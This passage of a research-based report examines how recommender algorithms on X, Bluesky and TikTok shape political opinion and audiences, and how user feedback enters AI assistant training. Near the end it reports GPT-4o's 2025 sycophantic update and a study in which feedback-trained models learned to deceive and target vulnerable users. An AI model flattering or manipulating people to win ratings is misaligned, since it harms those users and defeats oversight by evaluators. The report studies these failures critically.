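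| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party identity and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect in every row except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect in any row. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, since about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. In raw numbers, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on rejected the investigations into Trump, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

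Data from browser software that some participants installed help to explain the shift. The algorithmic feed contained slightly more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% against 15%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative political activists. The chronological feed also shows posts from accounts a person follows, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove those posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched it off kept following the same kinds of account.

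This is the strongest evidence so far that a real platform's recommender can change opinions. The researchers assigned feeds at random, worked independently of X and measured opinions in a separate survey. It is less certain whether the changes last. People answered the final survey while still using their assigned feed, and nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the changes last by comparing two different groups of people.

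Those two groups had initially chosen different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may also have differed in personality. Many users of the chronological feed had probably tried the algorithmic one before, because it was the default, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using it for the first time.

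X's algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents, though the change in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. This shift in one political direction is a change in what people believe, but it doesn't show a filter bubble, which would have moved each side further towards its own views.

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may change faster than party identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to shift. But hostility between parties can change quickly in some conditions. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving these posts up or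 down in people's feeds affected how they felt about the other party. These researchers chose the posts most likely to influence such feelings, while Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as the company had built it.

### Why the results differ

X contains much more politics than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with 7% of the median Facebook feed. The two teams classified posts differently and the participants on X were unusually active, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A change in ranking can therefore alter much more of someone's political reading on X than on Facebook.

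The participants' past use matters too, because a short experiment that removes an algorithm can show no effect even if the algorithm has already had a large one. As an invented example, if years on a platform had moved someone's opinions by 0.5 standard deviations, and half of this shift would fade in two years without the algorithm, then after three months the shift would have shrunk by only 0.04 standard deviations. That is far too little for an experiment like Nyhan and colleagues' to detect.

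Gauthier and colleagues cite a more drastic test, a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation also removed friends' posts, groups and everything else on the platform, so these experiments can't isolate the recommender's effect.

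Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that users' own choices, more than recommenders, determine what they consume. Much of the evidence fits this interpretation. Partisan viewers on YouTube went beyond what the recommender offered, and Liu and colleagues' participants favoured their own side by 4 to 5 percentage points more than random clicking would have produced, whichever menu they had. People can also find the same material elsewhere, so an experiment that changes one platform may find little effect. When the right-wing site Parler shut down, according to research that Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite, its users replaced its conspiratorial content with similar content from other sites.

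People on X also chose for themselves which accounts to follow after their feeds changed, but they wouldn't have made all of those choices without the algorithm. Some may have discovered activists whose views they already shared, and others may have changed their minds. Either way, a later study of their chronological feeds would attribute the result to the users.

The opposing interpretation is that short trials miss slow or lasting change. The X experiment supports this to some extent, because an algorithm can influence which accounts people follow, and those accounts still shape their feed after the algorithm is turned off. But the fact that short trials can't rule out slow effects isn't evidence that such effects exist, and the Spotify results show that a change in behaviour can fade within weeks. All of these experiments count against the claim that recommenders quickly radicalise large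 numbers of people. Recommenders could still influence opinions gradually, or influence a few people strongly.

Even a much longer trial of the same kind could miss some effects, because it compares people who share a platform. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and video makers may produce more of them, and people in both groups will see the results. Comparing the groups would therefore miss any influence the recommender has on what people make. Liu and colleagues note that their own experiments held the supply of videos largely fixed.

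## Do real audiences sort themselves between platforms, and do the models follow?

In the theory of competing platforms, people with different tastes gather on different platforms, and each platform's model then gets worse for people whose data it doesn't receive. Political audiences now differ sharply between platforms. But researchers measured this from what people post, and we can't infer from posts how well each platform's model would serve people who don't use that platform.

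### Six platforms in two elections

In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) compared Facebook, Reddit, Twitter (now X) and YouTube during the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections. For 2024 they added Bluesky, a newer network similar to Twitter, and Truth Social, which was Donald Trump's main outlet during the campaign.

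The researchers estimated users' politics from the news sites they linked to. Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating organisation, sorts news sites into seven categories, which the researchers converted to scores from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right). A user's leaning is the average score of their links. Someone who shares two left-centre articles (−0.33 each) and one from a right-wing site (0.66) scores 0, the same as someone who shares only centrist news.

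Twitter changed the most. Left and left-centre sites received 64% of the rated links in 2020 and 44% in 2024, and the share of users who leaned left fell while the share who leaned right rose. Some news sites that had been popular on Twitter were now popular on Bluesky. The New York Times attracted 10.4% of engagement with rated news links on Twitter in 2020 but 1.8% in 2024, when it attracted 11.4% on Bluesky. Bluesky's users leaned strongly left, and Truth Social's leaned towards the extreme right.

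The researchers also scored the similarity between platforms in the news sites their users engaged with, from 0 (no sites in common) to 1 (the same sites in the same proportions). Twitter in 2020 scored 0.61 with Bluesky in 2024, but only 0.48 with Twitter in 2024. The paper calls the engagement patterns on the old Twitter and Bluesky "nearly identical", which is too strong. Facebook scored higher, at 0.66, when compared with itself at an earlier date.

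Twitter's shift probably came more from a change in who was posting than from users changing their minds. Among 6,786 people who posted at least ten times in both elections, about 96% of those who leaned left in 2020 still leaned left in 2024, and 87% of those who leaned right still leaned right. Too few left-leaning users changed sides to explain much of the shift.

But Di Martino and colleagues didn't track individual users from Twitter to Bluesky, and they say their data don't support strong causal claims about migration. They also had to use different Twitter sources for the two elections. The 2020 links came from 126 million tweets collected through Twitter's search tool, and the 2024 links came from another team's dataset of about 22 million posts. Differences between the two datasets could explain some of the apparent shift.

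Sorting seems to have made Twitter's audience more evenly balanced. If a platform has 70 left-leaning users and 30 right-leaning ones, and 40 of the left-leaning users move to a new platform, the old platform is left with 30 of each and the new one has only left-leaning users. If something like this happened, X's learner receives more balanced political data than it did in 2020, and Bluesky's data are narrow.

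### How one-sided are the audiences?

The same team's earlier study of the 2020 election, *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2024), introduced the term "echo platform" for a platform where nearly everyone is like-minded. It covered nine platforms, including five "alt-tech" sites known for hosting far-right content. On the scale from −1 to +1, users' leanings had a standard deviation of about 0.4 on Facebook and Twitter, but only about 0.2 on Gab, Parler and Scored, three of the alt-tech sites.

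Reddit's users were as uniform as Scored's, though they leaned left. But the Reddit data came only from political communities, and the 2026 study used just one, r/Politics. Users of BitChute, an alt-tech video site, were as varied as Facebook's. For YouTube, the 2026 study took its links from video descriptions, so its "users" are people who upload videos, and their politics may be quite different from their viewers'.

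Links can also be a misleading sign of a community's politics. Voat, another alt-tech site, had many links to left-leaning news, but about 90% of them appeared in six communities, most of which were associated with the alt-right or conspiracy theories. The researchers suspect people were sharing these articles to mock them.

In *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) used what people wrote instead. They collected all activity on Bluesky from December 2024 to May 2025 and chose ten political topics. For each topic, a language model classified a user's position from up to ten English posts that the user had written or reposted. The table shows five of the topics.

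| Topic | Most common position | Neutral | Opposing position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 82% oppose it | 17% | 1% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 71% support Ukraine | 29% | 1% |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 75% support them | 20% | 5% |
| US–Canada relations | 47% support Canada | 46% | 7% |
| Diversity programmes | 53% support them | 27% | 20% |

The smallest figures are uncertain because Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the language model's labels, and the model sometimes misread sarcasm. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (Ameen and Healey, 2026) reports that 8.8% of users in another, hand-labelled Bluesky sample supported Trump. The samples differ, but the minority could be several times larger than 1%.

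Ameen and Healey compared about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social from the six months before the 2024 election, using ratings from a different organisation, AllSides. On a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), the average news source cited on Bluesky scored −1.34 and the average on Truth Social scored +1.25. Part of the Truth Social sample came from searches for trending hashtags such as #trump2024, which probably made the sample more uniform than the platform. Still, Bluesky comes out firmly on the left under both rating systems and in a direct reading of posts.

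A learner's data may be less narrow than these percentages suggest. Nearly a million people took part in Bluesky's discussion of the Trump administration, so even 1% of them is about 10,000 people, which could be enough for a model to learn from. Only about 13% of the Bluesky posts in the study were political. Game development was one of the largest other subjects, and people who vote differently can like the same posts about games. So an audience with very uniform politics can still give a recommender varied data about most of what it has to predict.

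### Why did people move?

In the theory, users who choose by quality go to the platform with the lowest loss for them. None of these studies measured loss, and people had many other reasons to switch platforms.

Some users moved because their community or platform was no longer available. Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a forum of nearly 800,000 Trump supporters, in June 2020, and Voat became a refuge for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory whose communities Reddit had banned. Brazil blocked X from August to October 2024. Salloum and colleagues list the block among the likely reasons for a surge in new follows on Bluesky, though other activity there stayed steady. Brazilians who moved then would have had to leave X however good its recommendations were.

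Others objected to a platform's management. Di Martino and colleagues note that many people left Twitter for Bluesky or Mastodon after changes in Twitter's leadership. On Bluesky, 80% of the people who discussed Elon Musk, X's owner, opposed him and about 1% supported him. This is consistent with people leaving Twitter because of him, although many may have joined Bluesky for another reason and disliked him anyway.

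Friends also influence which platform people choose. In June 2024 Bluesky introduced "starter packs", ready-made lists of accounts to follow, which make it easier for groups of friends to move together. Some people move for particular content, such as those who joined Truth Social to read Trump's posts. Better ranking wouldn't have brought his posts to Facebook.

Most of these reasons resemble platform loyalty more than a response to bad predictions. A person who refuses to use X because of its owner will stay away however well its model predicts their taste. The evidence is therefore more relevant to Narang and colleagues' model, in which groups with different loyalties, whatever their source, are enough to start specialisation, than to Hashimoto and colleagues' model, in which bad predictions have to drive people away. To find evidence that bad predictions drove people from X, researchers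 would have to show that those who left had been getting worse recommendations than similar people who stayed.

People can join Bluesky and keep using X. Someone might argue about politics on Bluesky and follow football on X, in which case X's learner would no longer receive their political reactions but would still receive the rest.

### Do models get worse for outsiders?

The evidence is weakest on this question. The studies of how audiences sort themselves did not test recommenders, and the finding that competing learners get worse for the general population comes from theoretical work that simulated the platforms. A real test would measure the loss of a platform's model on people who don't use that platform.

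A platform can't easily measure its recommender's loss for people who never join, so the closest substitute is its loss for newcomers. But recommenders predict badly for almost all new users at first, because they have no history to go on. As an invented example, suppose Bluesky's recommender is wrong about 15% of reactions from established users, 25% from left-leaning newcomers and 33% from right-leaning newcomers. The gap between right-leaning newcomers and established users is 18 points, but 10 of those also appear for left-leaning newcomers, who resemble the existing audience. The remaining 8 points are a better estimate of specialisation, though probably still too low, because conservatives who choose to join Bluesky are likely to have more in common with its users than conservatives who never would.

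*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) provides partial evidence. The study gave about 200 automated accounts different interests during the 2024 US election and recorded what TikTok recommended. The platform rarely showed the accounts news or politics. That would be a poor service to a newcomer who wanted political videos, but it isn't necessarily an error in the model. TikTok may have limited political content deliberately, or had little of it to offer. Because the accounts were automated, the study also couldn't measure whether users liked the recommendations.

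Events that move people between platforms for reasons unrelated to recommendations would provide better tests. Brazil's ban on X is one, because it sent people to Bluesky who might otherwise never have joined. Likes, reposts and follows on Bluesky are public, so researchers could train a model on reactions from before the ban, test it on the Brazilian arrivals and see how quickly it improved as their data came in. They would have to allow for the change of language. They would also have no record of posts that people saw and ignored, so they could study only part of what a recommender has to predict.

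### TikTok's American split

A larger test may already be under way. In 2024 the US Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operations or shut them down. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok in the US, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, promised that the venture would "retrain, test, and update the content recommendation algorithm on U.S. user data".

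This resembles an experiment because a law, rather than their tastes, separated the two groups of users. If the American model learns only from Americans, its predictions might improve for typical American tastes and get worse for tastes that are common abroad but rare in the US. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million TikTok users worldwide love Korean dramas and one million of them are American. A model trained only on American data would lose 98% of its examples of these fans but would still make recommendations for the one million Americans among them.

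But the announcement doesn't say that the venture will use only American data, although Fortune (2026) reported that it would. It also doesn't say whether the venture will train a model from scratch. If the venture continues training the existing model, that model may keep much of what it learned from the rest of the world.

By 6 March, the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm on US user data, according to a letter from its general counsel. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel quotes the letter in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) and relies on the company's account. In late May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture that it had released little information about the retraining. He asked which models it would retrain, whether it would use data on people's behaviour, and when the new models would go into service.

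It's also unclear how separate the two companies are. Markey's letter says ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture. Investors in rival companies and a former TikTok employee are suing the US government over the deal, and their filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), alleges a "deep" continuing relationship between the two. If ByteDance does still supply models or updates, a comparison between American and foreign users would understate the effect of separating their data.

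After the U.S. takeover of TikTok, some users complained that the new owners were suppressing political videos. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), the first before-and-after study, appeared within weeks and counted public posts containing certain keywords from 1 to 29 January. Posts about Trump and about immigration enforcement fell almost to zero on 25 January, three days after the takeover, but so did posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". Posting recovered within about a day, and views also began to rebound. This pattern fits the server outage that TikTok reported much better than it fits political suppression.

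The researchers couldn't examine anyone's personal feed, though, and they say they can't rule out a change to the recommender. Their data also end one week after the takeover, probably too early to show much effect of retraining.

In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded hourly view counts over a later period, 3 to 28 April, for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political issues. When they treated all 556,946 counts as independent, one side seemed to reach fewer people, and by the usual test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But 99 hourly counts of the same video are almost the same observation repeated. When they compared accounts instead, the difference disappeared, and they could rule out moderate or large gaps on the two issues with enough videos.

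The study has no data from before the takeover, so it can't show whether anything changed. It also measures how many people a video reaches, but not whether they want to see it. A recommender could give both sides equal reach while sending each side's videos to viewers who don't want them.

Researchers have some records from before the takeover. PsyPost describes a 2024 audit of TikTok in which bots watched up to 400 videos by either Republican or Democratic creators and then recorded what the app recommended, collecting more than 280,000 videos over 27 weeks. Ge and colleagues' accounts provide another record. Repeating either audit now would show whether American feeds have changed, but they would probably have changed even without the takeover, because 2024 was an election year. Running the same bots in Canada would do little to separate the effect of the takeover from that of the election,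 because these audits have no matching Canadian records from 2024.

The venture and ByteDance could run a much better test, because Canadians still use ByteDance's version of the app. The companies could try the retrained American model on a sample of Canadian users' past reactions and compare its errors with those of the model it replaced. If the errors had grown for Canadians and shrunk for Americans, that would be direct evidence that a real recommender had specialised.

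## What does this mean for AI assistants meant to serve everyone?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also compete for users and learn partly from the ones they win, and Narang and colleagues name language-model services as a market where their theory applies. But users' reactions are only a small part of what an assistant is trained on. A company first *pretrains* a language model to predict text, using trillions of words from the web and elsewhere. It then *post-trains* the model by showing it good answers and rewarding the kinds of answer the company wants. Users' best-documented role is in this second stage.

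### Where users enter the training

Companies need permission to train on people's conversations. OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business customers by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic lets individual users choose whether it trains on their conversations, but according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, this doesn't apply to its business, government and education services. An assistant can therefore keep users without learning from them. If lawyers mostly use an assistant through their firms' accounts, its developer may have few legal conversations to train on, even if it is popular with them.

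Rating buttons filter users differently. If someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic may also train on conversations that users send as feedback. Most people have little reason to press either button, so those who do may be unusual.

These filters can compound. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of equal size. People in Group A are twice as likely to use the assistant, and those who do are more willing to share their conversations and press feedback buttons.

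| Stage | Group A | Group B | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Use the assistant | 300 | 150 | 67% |
| Let the company train on their conversations | 210 | 75 | 74% |
| Rate an answer | 30 | 6 | 83% |

The company could give each rating from group B five times as much weight, but it would depend heavily on six people. It would also have to assume that those six resemble the 350 members of group B who don't use the assistant.

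Users also help decide which version of a model OpenAI releases. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company tries a promising new version on a small number of users in an A/B test. It compares versions by users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use ChatGPT. These tests include only people who already use the product.

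Paid workers provide much of the remaining human feedback. Anthropic recruits people through data-work platforms to choose between answers, test safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card doesn't give their number or where they live. OpenAI lists its sources as trainers, testers who look for harmful behaviour, employees, and users whose settings allow it. Paid workers needn't be fans of the product, so user selection doesn't apply to them in the same way, but recruitment also selects some kinds of people over others.

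How much each group counts is unclear. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, confirms that the company used data from its other products and may train on ChatGPT and Codex interactions. OpenAI also had experienced professionals create examples of office work. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds that the company may use data from employees who try internal versions. Neither company gives the proportion of data from each source. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that many such summaries were vague or incomplete, and that researchers couldn't find any for 46 models.

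OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on interactions with GPT-6 Astra. We'd expect that, since the model came out the day after the summary. The feedback loop runs from one generation of models to the next, so people who liked earlier versions of ChatGPT help shape a model that newcomers will use.

### Do assistants have different audiences?

ChatGPT's audience has become much broader. About 80% of its early users had typically masculine first names, but by June 2025, 52% had typically feminine ones, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, which reported on OpenAI's first large usage study. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly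 every country.

Claude's audience leans much more towards programming. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that people in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of the users it surveyed and a similar share of Claude's usage, while these jobs account for 4% of US employment. Drivers, cooks and builders were underrepresented in both the survey and the usage data. The survey left out anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which would exclude most people who had tried Claude and found little use for it.

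The two assistants also seem to do different work. Code and other technical output made up about a sixth of conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products, while technical help made up about 5% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025, down from 12% a year earlier, as Quartz reported. The companies classify tasks differently, and the figures are almost a year apart. OpenAI's figures also exclude business accounts and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, warns that excluding them probably understates technical use. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference.

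Usage figures can't show whether either model has specialised because of its users' data. Anthropic may have decided to build a good programming assistant and attracted programmers as a result. Showing specialisation in this report's sense would require evidence that training on those programmers' conversations made Claude worse for other people.

ChatGPT's history counts against the simplest version of the theory. If early users' data had made the model steadily worse for everyone else, we would expect its audience to have stayed narrow, but it broadened. This is only moderately strong evidence, because price, publicity and new features also attract people, and a group can grow even while its members get worse answers than others. The published figures show how many people in each group are active, but not how many gave up because the answers were poor.

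### What a billion users can't supply

OpenAI now says ChatGPT has more than a billion users. One problem in the theory of competing platforms was that a learner started with so few examples that it missed some types of user by chance. An audience of a billion solves that problem. If one user in 10,000 has a rare disease, 100,000 in a billion have it.

Having more users doesn't correct for the bias that comes from people choosing whether to become users. A billion people are roughly one in eight of the world's population. Suppose 80% of them would be satisfied with a certain kind of answer. If we know nothing about everyone else, the share of the world's population that would be satisfied could be anywhere from 10% to 97.5%. A random sample of 1,000 people from the full population would narrow this to within about three percentage points. Nobody can draw a perfectly random sample of humanity,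 but the comparison shows why a small, well-chosen sample can be more informative than clicks from a billion users.

A large audience also doesn't ensure that the developer gives a small group much weight. Those 100,000 patients still make up 0.01% of users, so an answer that fails all of them barely changes the average rating.

### The update that users liked

The best-documented case of user feedback misdirecting an assistant involved its existing users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

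During post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several *reward signals*, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

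An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can make a worse answer score higher. A man asks whether he should put his savings into a business idea that has an obvious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal, and a flattering one scores 0.5. The chance of a thumbs up is 50% for the candid answer and 90% for the flattering one. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w and 0.5 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher only if w exceeds 0.75. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

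OpenAI's checks before release also relied on users' approval. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

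The GPT-4o update served current users badly even though their ratings were favourable. Overspecialisation is a different problem, because it leaves current users well served. Collecting ratings from a perfectly representative sample of people wouldn't have fixed the update, since most people enjoy praise. More careful ratings wouldn't fix overspecialisation either, because even if every programmer using an assistant rated it with perfect care, the developer would still know little about what nurses need.

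The two problems could become connected if people who dislike flattery leave. Those who remain may reward it even more, and later versions could become worse for the people who left. This is conjecture, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days and didn't report who stopped using ChatGPT because of it.

### A model that can tell users apart

Five months before OpenAI's update, Williams and Carroll (2024) studied a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

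Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary behaviour earns an average rating of 0.7 from every user, while manipulation earns 1.0 from the 2% who are vulnerable and 0.2 from everyone else. A system would then get the highest average rating by manipulating only the vulnerable users.

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.216 |
| Manipulate no one | 0.700 |
| Manipulate only vulnerable users | 0.706 |

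Targeting raises the average by less than 1%, which a small A/B test would probably miss, but reinforcement learning can still favour it. Checking conversations by hand may not help much either, because a reviewer who reads 100 conversations from randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user.

In the opera example, the best model could tell the two groups apart and so serve both. Williams and Carroll's models used the same ability to mistreat a minority. Whether this ability helps people depends on what the training rewards. However, the experiment deliberately included simulated users who would be pleased by manipulation, so it shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often deployed assistants behave this way. The GPT-4o update is evidence that ratings from real users can also make a model behave worse, though OpenAI doesn't describe the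 model as singling out vulnerable people.

### Could beliefs go round the same loop?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower loop through people's beliefs. Models learn beliefs from people's text and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them and write more text, which is used to train later models. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this reduces the variety of beliefs and could entrench false ones. They use a mathematical model and simulations of interacting language models to show how this could happen. In logs of real conversations with GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions.

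The drops are consistent with the hypothesis but are weaker evidence than the simulations might suggest. A new version can attract different people or lead the same people to use it for different tasks, and either change could make conversations less varied without changing anyone's beliefs. To tell whether beliefs changed, researchers would need to measure what people believe away from the assistant, before and after they use it, as with the music service whose jazz share rose.

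### How far does the comparison with recommenders hold?

Pretraining is the strongest reason to expect assistants to avoid the overspecialisation trap. A new music service may have no data on people who have never opened it, but the builders of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each trained their models on more than ten trillion *tokens* (words and word fragments), and much of that text came from people who have never used either product. Anthropic deliberately included languages with few speakers, such as Basque and Breton. The web underrepresents people who write little online, but it is far more varied than one company's customers.

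An assistant also adapts to context. In the proof of the trap, each platform had to apply one slope to everyone, but a language model can explain compound interest to a child and then to an accountant without becoming worse at either. And since people type their own questions, they can ask about rock music even if the assistant has talked only about jazz.

These are good reasons to think the worst results about simple competing models won't carry over directly. But a milder problem is still possible, because a model may not do by default everything it could do for someone. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who ask an assistant about a bad cough live near a pharmacy. "Ask your pharmacist" suits them, but it is useless to the other ten. The model can give different advice if one of those ten mentions that the nearest pharmacy is a day's journey away, but many won't think to mention it. The model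 could ask first, but raters who live near a pharmacy might find the question tiresome and give the response a lower rating. Post-training would then teach the model not to ask, even though it had learned about remote villages in pretraining.

Exposure selection also has a counterpart here, because a rater can only compare answers the model has written. If both answers reflect similar values, the rater's choice won't show that they would have preferred something quite different.

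Some gaps between groups have nothing to do with user selection. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, but this could be simply because some languages have much less text to learn from. The analogy with recommenders is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about post-training, and we can't yet tell from the published data how large the effect is.

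### How averaging can erase a minority

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can produce a model that ignores some of them. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and the company trains a *reward model* to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

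1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 80% of raters always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer long ones. The reward model fits this by scoring short answers about 1.39 points higher (ln(0.8/0.2)). This is how it would score them if all the ratings came from one person who usually prefers short answers. The company then trains the assistant to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The table shows the result if the original model wrote short and long answers equally often.

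| Strength of the penalty | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, the answers the minority prefers disappear. The first row serves people worse than the last, even though its answers match the split among raters and so seem fair. If the assistant picks a length at random with those odds, it satisfies the majority 80% of the time and the minority 20% of the time, which averages to 68% of people. Always writing short answers would satisfy 80%. To satisfy everyone, the assistant has to give each person the length they prefer.

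Comparisons can also hide how much people care. If short answers are worth 1 point more to each person in the majority and 8 points less to each person in the minority, switching everyone to short answers lowers the average by 0.8 points, but the votes would still be 80 to 20 in favour. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that when users' preferences differ, the ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average under standard RLHF can, in some settings, be arbitrarily large. Like the theorem about the overspecialisation trap, this describes a worst case that real groups of raters may never approach.

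One remedy is to model groups of raters separately, then train for whichever group is least satisfied, much as DRO protects the worst-served users of a platform. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tested this on language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It improved results for minority groups by more than 33% over ordinary RLHF, without worsening results for the majority. The tests used small models and preferences that differed in simple, known ways, so the improvement could be smaller where groups are harder to identify.

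Another remedy is to let the assistant learn each user's preferences, for instance by remembering past conversations. The assistant could then give long answers to the people who want them, but it could also give people more of whatever they approve of. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Asking people who didn't choose the product

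A developer can avoid relying on its own users by recruiting a panel. In an early example, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, recorded their backgrounds and asked them to rate answers from 21 language models in about 8,000 conversations. The panel was broad, but it averaged only 20 people per country.

In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied representative samples from five countries, with 15,000 participants in total, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A standard dataset of comparisons couldn't teach a model about some of the main differences in people's values, however representative the raters were, because the answers they chose between were too alike.

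They solved this by prompting models to write sets of deliberately varied answers. Alignment methods then learned people's differing preferences significantly better. The team used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons and released them publicly. Offering varied answers is an assistant's equivalent of exploration, and the result suggests that a company may gain little from recruiting a better panel if it shows that panel the same narrow range of answers.

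Panels also have limits. People who sign up for paid surveys differ from people who don't, and they may not take much care when rating answers to questions they would never ask. A panel that mirrors the population also contains few people from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of a panel of 1,000, an estimate based on its 20 members could be off by about 22 percentage points. Recruiting 400 people from that group would reduce this to about five points. The developer can then give their answers less weight when averaging across the whole population.

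### What a developer should measure

Companies that want an assistant to work for everyone should measure its loss separately for different groups, including people who don't use it. The loss could be the share of tasks the assistant fails to help with. The table uses invented numbers to compare two versions of an assistant this way.

| Group | Share of population | Failures, old version | Failures, new version |
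|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Former users | 5% | 20% | 26% |
| People who have never used it | 75% | 18% | 21% |
| Full population | 100% | 16.5% | 18.7% |

An A/B test would cover only the first row and favour the new version. Whether the company should release it anyway depends on who the assistant is for, but without the other rows the company wouldn't know it had a choice to make.

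To fill in those rows, the company could pay former users and people who have never used the assistant to try both versions on problems from their own lives. Giving everyone the same test questions would be cheaper, but a list written by employees or current users would leave out much of what other people need. Newcomers may also fail because they haven't learned to use an assistant, so a fair test would give them some practice first or compare them with newcomers who resemble the existing audience.

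The groups should be finer than the three in the table. The company could divide users by language, age, occupation and disability, and by whether they reach the assistant through a business account whose conversations it never trains on. The company could also publish each group's share of users, training conversations, ratings and paid raters, which would show where in the process a group drops out.

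Satisfaction alone isn't a sufficient measure for any of these groups. The man with the flawed business idea would probably have given the flattering answer a thumbs up. He might rate it differently if the company asked again six months later, and an independent expert could have spotted the flaw on the first day.
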